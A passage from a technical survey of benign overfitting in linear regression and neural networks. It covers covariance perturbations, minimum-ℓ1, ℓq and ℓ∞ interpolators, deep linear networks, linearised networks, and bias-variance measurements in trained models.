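In practice, analysts have to estimate the covariance, and it may change when the features or the population change. Imanov and colleagues show that a change that is tiny relative to the largest eigenvalue can still matter, because the variance depends on how the eigenvalues compare with κ.

When the input covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n², κ is close to 1/n, far above the small eigenvalues, and the variance goes to zero as n grows. Raising n of the small eigenvalues to 1/n changes only about one eigenvalue in n, and none by more than 1/n. The model still has n² + 1 parameters, and for Gaussian inputs the data matrix still has rank n, but the test variance now approaches 0.171σ², so the overfitting is tempered rather than benign.

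The raised eigenvalues are now comparable to κ. Writing κ = K/n and letting n grow, the equation that determines κ becomes

1/(1 + K) + 1/K = 1,

whose positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Each of the n raised directions has a share of 1/(1 + K), or 0.382, in the row space. Their squared shares add up to 0.146n, so df₂/n approaches 0.146. The effective ranks detect the same change. After removing the largest eigenvalue, R₁ falls from n² to about 4n, and n/R₁ rises from 1/n to about 1/4. In simulations with 240 examples and about 57,600 features, df₂/n, inferred from the variance, was 0.151, compared with a predicted 0.148.

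Added variation can make overfitting benign even when its total variance goes to zero. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* gives an example where the tail has a total variance of 1/n, spread over n³ directions. Adding a similar total to a number of directions proportional to n makes the tail too uneven for the overfitting to stay benign.

A very large change to the covariance can be harmless if it affects few directions. Imanov and colleagues prove that changing the covariance by any symmetric matrix of rank k, regardless of its size, moves df₂/n by at most 3k/n, provided the original and changed covariances both have rank greater than n. The bound holds because a rank-k change alters the number of eigenvalues above any given level by at most k. For 200 examples and 4,000 equal eigenvalues, they multiplied up to 80 of the eigenvalues by as much as a million, and df₂/n shifted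 by roughly k/n.

*Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* proves that if two groups of features each satisfy all three of Bartlett and colleagues' conditions, then the combined set does too, however the groups are correlated. The guarantee fails if overfitting is benign in each group only because of where a particular signal lies. The paper constructs two such groups whose combination has an excess error that does not vanish.

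The results of Imanov and colleagues apply to the df₂ approximation, so they hold for the actual variance only where that approximation is accurate. The approximation failed in their experiment with digit images when they amplified the 20 strongest directions. With 300 examples, the rank bound allows a shift of at most 0.2. The shift inferred from the simulated variance was 0.215, although the excess is within sampling error.

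## Other norms, deep linear models and neural networks

The variance formulas so far rely on the solution being a fixed matrix, X⁺, times the labels. This is no longer true if we select the interpolator by a different norm, and in a neural network the features can also change during training. As shown earlier, though, every interpolator has an in-sample variance of σ² and, for Gaussian features with an invertible covariance, an average excess error of at least σ²n/(p − n − 1). More precise results depend on the model and on how training selects a solution.

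### Choosing a different norm

Take the earlier training inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels y₁ and y₂. If t is the third parameter, every interpolator has the form (y₁ − t, y₂ − t, t). The minimum-norm solution sets t to the mean of 0, y₁ and y₂. Minimising the sum of absolute values, known as the ℓ1 norm, sets t to their median. Minimising the largest absolute value, the ℓ∞ norm, sets t halfway between the smallest and the largest. For labels 1 and 5:

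| Norm minimised | t | Solution | Prediction at (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | (0, 4, 1) | 0 |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | 2 | (−1, 3, 2) | −1 |
| ℓ∞ | 2.5 | (−1.5, 2.5, 2.5) | −1.5 |

The minimum-ℓ2 solution is a linear function of the labels, but the minimum-ℓ1 solution is not. Suppose X has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so that the solutions that fit labels y₁ and y₂ are (y₁ − t, y₂ − t, t) for any t. The ℓ2 norm is smallest when t is the mean of y₁, y₂ and 0, which is linear in the labels. The ℓ1 norm is smallest when t is their median, which is not. For example, the minimum-ℓ1 solution is (1, 0, 0) for labels 1 and 0, and (0, 5, 0) for labels 0 and 5. These solutions add up to (1, 5, 0), but the minimum-ℓ1 solution for the summed labels, 1 and 5, is (0, 4, 1). No matrix can therefore map the labels to the minimum-ℓ1 solution, as X⁺ does for the minimum-ℓ2 solution, and the effect of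 the noise depends on the signal.

For instance, suppose Σ = I and the noise is small. If the true labels are 1 and 5, the minimum-ℓ1 solution is (0, y₂ − y₁, y₁), with a test variance of 3σ². If the true labels are −5 and 5, the solution is (y₁, y₂, 0), with a test variance of 2σ². The minimum-norm solution has a test variance of 4σ²/3 in both cases.

### Why sparse interpolators handle noise badly

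The minimum-ℓ1 solution in the table has a parameter equal to zero. However large p is, there is always an ℓ1 minimiser with at most n nonzero parameters. This sparsity helps when only a few features matter, but Muthukumar and colleagues show that using so few parameters is a poor way to fit noise.

Suppose the labels are pure noise and Σ = I, so that the excess error is the squared length of the fitted parameters. A solution that uses only n features must satisfy X_Sθ_S = ε, where X_S contains the n chosen columns of X. Hence

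‖θ_S‖² ≥ ‖ε‖²/s²,

where s is the largest singular value of X_S. If all p Gaussian columns were available and p was much larger than n, the largest squared singular value would be about p. For n columns it is at most a constant times n ln(p/n), even if we choose the columns after seeing the data. Since ‖ε‖² is about nσ², the excess error is at least of order σ²/ln(p/n), whereas the minimum-norm solution achieves about σ²n/p on the same noise. The bound also applies to orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects one feature at a time, and to any other method that fits a fixed share of the labels with n features.

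For some time, it was unclear whether the ℓ1 error goes to zero. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, recount that earlier upper bounds were of order σ² and one group conjectured that the error would not vanish. Wang and colleagues refuted this in 2022, finding that the error is σ²/ln(p/n) to leading order for independent Gaussian features and a sufficiently sparse signal. Kur and Pathak recover this result by a geometric argument. With 100 examples, increasing the number of features from 10,000 to a million reduces this leading term from 0.22σ² to 0.11σ², and the average error of the best possible interpolator from 0.01σ² to 0.0001σ².

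Sparse interpolators can still be better, because they preserve a sparse signal that the minimum-norm solution would spread over many features. Muthukumar and colleagues found that the sparse methods had much lower errors in simulations with 5,000 examples and 500 relevant features. They also propose a two-step interpolator, which first estimates the signal with a sparse method and then fits what remains with the minimum-norm solution. For sparse signals, its error is of the same order as that of the best possible interpolator.

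### Between and beyond ℓ1 and ℓ2

The ℓq norm is (|θ₁|^q + … + |θ_p|^q)^(1/q). Values of q between 1 and 2 offer a compromise, since they favour sparse solutions less strongly than ℓ1. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, study this for a signal in a few features, with independent features of equal variance and noise of variance 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared bias is at most of order

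p^(2q−2)/n^q,

and the test variance is n/p times a factor that grows exponentially in 1/(q − 1). With p = n², the bias term is n^(3q−4), so it vanishes only if q is below 4/3. The variance is about 1/n times the exponential factor, which becomes very large as q approaches 1. A good choice of q is therefore slightly above 1. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, cite an earlier result for Gaussian inputs in which such a choice brings the error close to σ²/n, compared with σ²/ln n for ℓ1.

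Earlier proofs for norms other than ℓ2 mostly required Gaussian inputs. Kur and Bizeul replace this with independent, symmetric features with light tails, and two other papers from 2026 also allow features of unequal variance. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* proves that overfitting can be benign for any fixed q above 1, including ℓ∞. It assumes independent features with light tails, and, in its simplest version, that a few strong features contain the signal and m weak ones have equal variance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, m must grow faster than n if q is at least 2, and faster than

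n^(q′/2), where q′ = q/(q − 1),

if q is less than 2. With 100 examples, m would have to be well above 100 for q = 2, above 1,000 for q = 1.5, and above a million for q = 1.2.

Adamczak and colleagues replace the light tails with a limited number of finite moments. For q between 1 and 2, their variance condition uses a generalised effective rank,

(Σᵢ λᵢ^(q′/2))²/Σᵢ λᵢ^(q′),

where the sums run over the weak features. At q = 2 this is the effective rank R_k from the theory of the minimum-norm solution, and the full set of conditions matches the best known ones. The features need slightly more than 2q′ finite moments, which means 4 for q = 2 and 12 for q = 1.2. This number grows without limit as q approaches 1, so the distribution of the inputs matters more and more.

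The result fails at q = 1. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* gives an example with one strong feature equal to ±1 and many weak features equal to ±s. If there are enough weak features for every pattern of n signs to occur, they can fit a vector of errors z using weights with ℓ1 norm max|zᵢ|/s. In the minimum-ℓ1 solution, the strong feature's weight is therefore set mainly to reduce the largest error, so it is very sensitive to extreme labels. With Gaussian weak features of the same variance, the ℓ1 norm needed is roughly proportional to ‖z‖, and the strong feature's weight is close to its least-squares value.

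For a suitable noise distribution, the excess error in the ±s example is at least σ²(ln n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. Gaussian inputs with the same covariance give benign overfitting, so the covariance alone does not determine whether overfitting is benign for minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolation. The proof requires more than 2n × 2ⁿ features, about 2.5 × 10³² for 100 examples, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that failure is common in practice.

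The ℓ∞ norm is relevant because Adam selects the minimum-ℓ∞ solution in some settings. The theorem limits the variance s² of the weak features more strictly for this norm, requiring s²m² to be small compared with n, rather than s²m as for ℓ2. In the earlier example with m = 10,000 weak directions and n = 100 examples, rescaling the strong features to variance 1 gives s² = 0.00001. Then s²m is 0.1 and s²m² is 1,000, so the condition holds for the minimum-ℓ2 solution but fails for the minimum-ℓ∞ solution.

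### Deep linear models

A deep linear network multiplies its input x by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear step between them. Its predictions therefore have the form xᵀθ for some vector θ, but gradient descent updates the matrices instead of θ. Chatterji and Long (2023) analyse such networks, trained to an exact fit, in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*.

The row-space part of θ equals the minimum-norm solution, as it does for any interpolator. Chatterji and Long conclude that the variance given the inputs is exactly that of the minimum-norm solution, so depth does not make fitted noise less harmful. They treat the null-space part of θ as additional bias. Their bound on it depends on the initial weights, how large the weights become during training, and how quickly the training error falls.

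However, the null-space part can also vary with the label noise. Consider a network with one hidden unit, which predicts v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and a single training example at (1, 0) with label y. Suppose w₁ starts at 0, and w₂ and v start at 1. Training never changes w₂, because x₂ is zero. With very small gradient steps, v² − w₁² stays at 1, so fitting y = 0 leaves v at 1 and fitting y = 2 raises it to about 1.60. The network's prediction at (0, 1) is v, so it depends on the label and has positive variance under the definition used for linear regression. The minimum-norm solution always predicts 0 there, so it has no variance at this input.

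The two variances are equal if the first layer starts at zero, because the null-space part of θ then stays at zero. Chatterji and Long prove that small random starting weights in the first layer add little error if the last layer starts large enough and the network is wide enough. One part of their bound shrinks with width, but the bound grows with depth.

They trained three-layer linear networks on 100 examples, and the excess error was close to that of the minimum-norm solution when either the first or the last layer started near zero. The error rose as the starting weights grew. They also trained networks with rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero, on 500 examples with ten-dimensional inputs, where the true function was itself a small network. In these networks the error also rose with the scale of the first layer's starting weights, but not noticeably with that of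 the last layer's.

### Linearised neural networks

The link between linear regression and nonlinear networks comes from approximating a network near its initial weights w₀. Let f(x; w) be its output at input x, and let φ(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, taken at w₀. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x)ᵀ(w − w₀).

The right side is nonlinear in x but linear in w, so φ(x) acts as a feature vector with one entry per parameter. Let J be the matrix with rows φ(x₁)ᵀ, …, φ(x_n)ᵀ, and let f₀ be the vector of initial predictions on the training inputs. Gradient descent on the squared error begins with no change in the weights, so it converges to the minimum-norm change, J⁺(y − f₀). The results for linear regression then apply with J in place of X. For a fixed initialisation, the in-sample variance is σ² times the rank of J divided by n, and the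 variance at a new input x is

σ²φ(x)ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁺φ(x).

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the bias-variance decomposition to ridge penalties and early stopping, but still assumes that the gradient features stay fixed.

Very wide networks can satisfy this assumption. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of h smooth units and divides its output by √h. As h grows with the training set fixed, the length of φ(x) and the total distance the weights must move to fit the labels both stay roughly constant. This movement is spread over h units, so each unit's weights move by only about 1/√h, and the relative change in φ(x) is also of order 1/√h. The argument also requires small gradient steps and a kernel matrix JJᵀ whose smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero.

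If the output is divided by h instead, the weights must move much further, and the features can change substantially even in a wide network. The approximation can also fail after long training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because the weights keep growing after the network has classified every example correctly.

A network with a frozen random first layer is exactly linear in its trainable weights. Finite width still matters because the random features differ from their average behaviour. In simulations with one-dimensional targets, *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) found that the resulting correction to the training error shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/width.

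As in linear regression, random initial weights can add variance at new inputs. With the 1/√h scaling, this variance approaches a positive value as the width grows, unless the initial output is made small or subtracted.

Practical networks often learn useful features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the formula for minimum-norm linear regression does not capture this. Kur and Bizeul observe that most work on benign overfitting in nonlinear models covers settings where linearisation is accurate or the method averages nearby labels. For shallow networks, Adamczak and colleagues consider a different linear description more promising. Its features are all possible hidden units, and its norm is not Euclidean. Under this description, the results for other norms would be relevant to networks that learn features.

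### Bias and variance in trained networks

Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer. They used MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), a subset of MNIST with only 100 training examples, and a regression task with 80 noisy points from a sine curve. For each width, they trained 50 networks on bootstrap training sets, sampled with replacement from the original set. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, and usually kept training long after the networks had classified every training example correctly.

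Both bias and variance fell as the networks became wider, even with 100 examples. On the sine task, networks of width 10,000 learned curves much more similar to one another than networks of width 15 did. The variance also fell with full-batch gradient descent and with L-BFGS, an optimiser that approximates second derivatives. On the small MNIST set, Neal and colleagues tuned the step size for each width, and with a single step size the bias did not fall steadily. The variance followed a different trend when they varied depth instead.

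They then divided the variance into two parts, using ten training sets with ten random seeds each, for a total of 100 networks per width. The variance due to optimisation is the variance between seeds for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. The variance due to sampling is the variance between training sets after averaging the predictions over seeds. As the networks grew, the sampling part rose slowly and levelled off, while the optimisation part fell enough to reduce the total variance.

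The plateau resembles the in-sample variance of a linear model, which stops growing once the rank reaches n. But the experiments do not test that formula, because they involved redrawing the training examples instead of the label noise, and measuring the variance on test images. A bootstrap set also contains only about 63% of the original examples, and any two overlap heavily, so bootstrap sets vary differently from independent samples.

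*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that as width increased, the bias fell steadily while the variance rose to a peak and then fell. Without added label noise, the peak was usually too small to interrupt the fall in total error. Replacing some labels with random classes raised the variance enough to produce double descent in the total error. The steady fall in variance that Neal and colleagues observed is therefore consistent with their networks all being wider than the width at which variance peaks.

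A more recent thesis-length study, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), also found a peak, slightly below the width at which networks first fit all the training data. It trained 20 networks per width on CIFAR images, using disjoint training sets of 10,000 images to avoid the overlap of bootstrap samples. The networks used weight decay and cross-entropy loss, so their training was more typical but further from minimum-norm regression.

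Splitting the variance into sampling and optimisation also hides an interaction between them, since the effect of a random seed can depend on the training set. Averaging over seeds first, as Neal and colleagues did, assigns all of this interaction to optimisation. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) separates out the interaction for regression on random features and proves that it makes the variance diverge at the interpolation threshold. This explains why averaging over either initialisations or resampled training sets can remove the peak. The divergence can occur without label noise, although noise makes it worse.

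A plateau is also not guaranteed when labels are noisy. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) analyses a two-layer linear network with a random first layer and a ridge penalty on the second. The variance due to label noise rises steadily with width, so if the noise is large relative to the sample size, the test error is lowest at an intermediate width. This does not contradict the results for the minimum-norm solution, because the penalty prevents exact interpolation.

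### Does learning stay in a small subspace?

To extend their linear argument to neural networks, Neal and colleagues assume that learning takes place in a subspace of the parameter space that depends only on the task. Under this assumption, the components outside the subspace do not affect training, and training always reaches the same components inside it, whatever the initial weights. The subspace replaces the row space of X, and its dimension replaces the rank. They argue that changing the number of parameters then changes the variance due to sampling only if it changes this dimension.

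The last step is too strong even for linear regression, because the variance on new inputs can differ when the dimension is the same, as the two data sets of rank 2 showed. For the conclusion to hold, the network's response to noise along those directions must also stay similar as its width changes.

Neal and colleagues call their assumptions strong but cite several findings in support. One study found that the number of parameters needed to learn a given task was roughly independent of the network's size. Others examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and found a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies mostly in the span of the top Hessian eigenvectors, about one per class, and that this subspace changes slowly.

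However, most of the gradient can lie in a subspace that contributes little to learning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) tested this by restricting the updates after a period of normal training. The training loss stopped falling when updates were confined to the top Hessian subspace, but fell much as in unrestricted training when that subspace was removed from the updates. Removing it from the start often made training unstable at large step sizes. The top Hessian subspace is therefore a poor candidate for the subspace that Neal and colleagues need.

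*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) provides better support, using a different matrix, the training Jacobian, which measures how the final parameters respond to small changes in the initial ones. In many directions, called the bulk, training leaves these changes almost unaltered. Training restricted to the bulk made no progress unless it included around 4,000 directions, whereas training restricted to the remaining directions worked about as well as normal training. This is close to the assumed separation between directions that matter and directions that training ignores, but it does not show that the number of useful directions stays fixed as networks grow.

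*Flat oceans* (2026) addresses that question by comparing the number of invariant directions, along which parameters can move without affecting the fit, across networks of different widths and depths. It compares the networks both after the same amount of training and at similar accuracy. Its full multilayer constructions so far cover only width 64, so they cannot yet establish how the number changes with width.

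Feature learning complicates this further. In a linearised network, the initial weights and the training inputs determine the row space of J, independently of the labels. If the gradient features change during training, this space changes too, and the labels influence how. Label noise can then affect both the directions in which the network learns and the values it fits along them. In the one-hidden-unit example, for instance, the label changed v, which scales the gradient with respect to w₂. A large update to the features also made the variance formula inaccurate in the network experiment by Imanov and colleagues.
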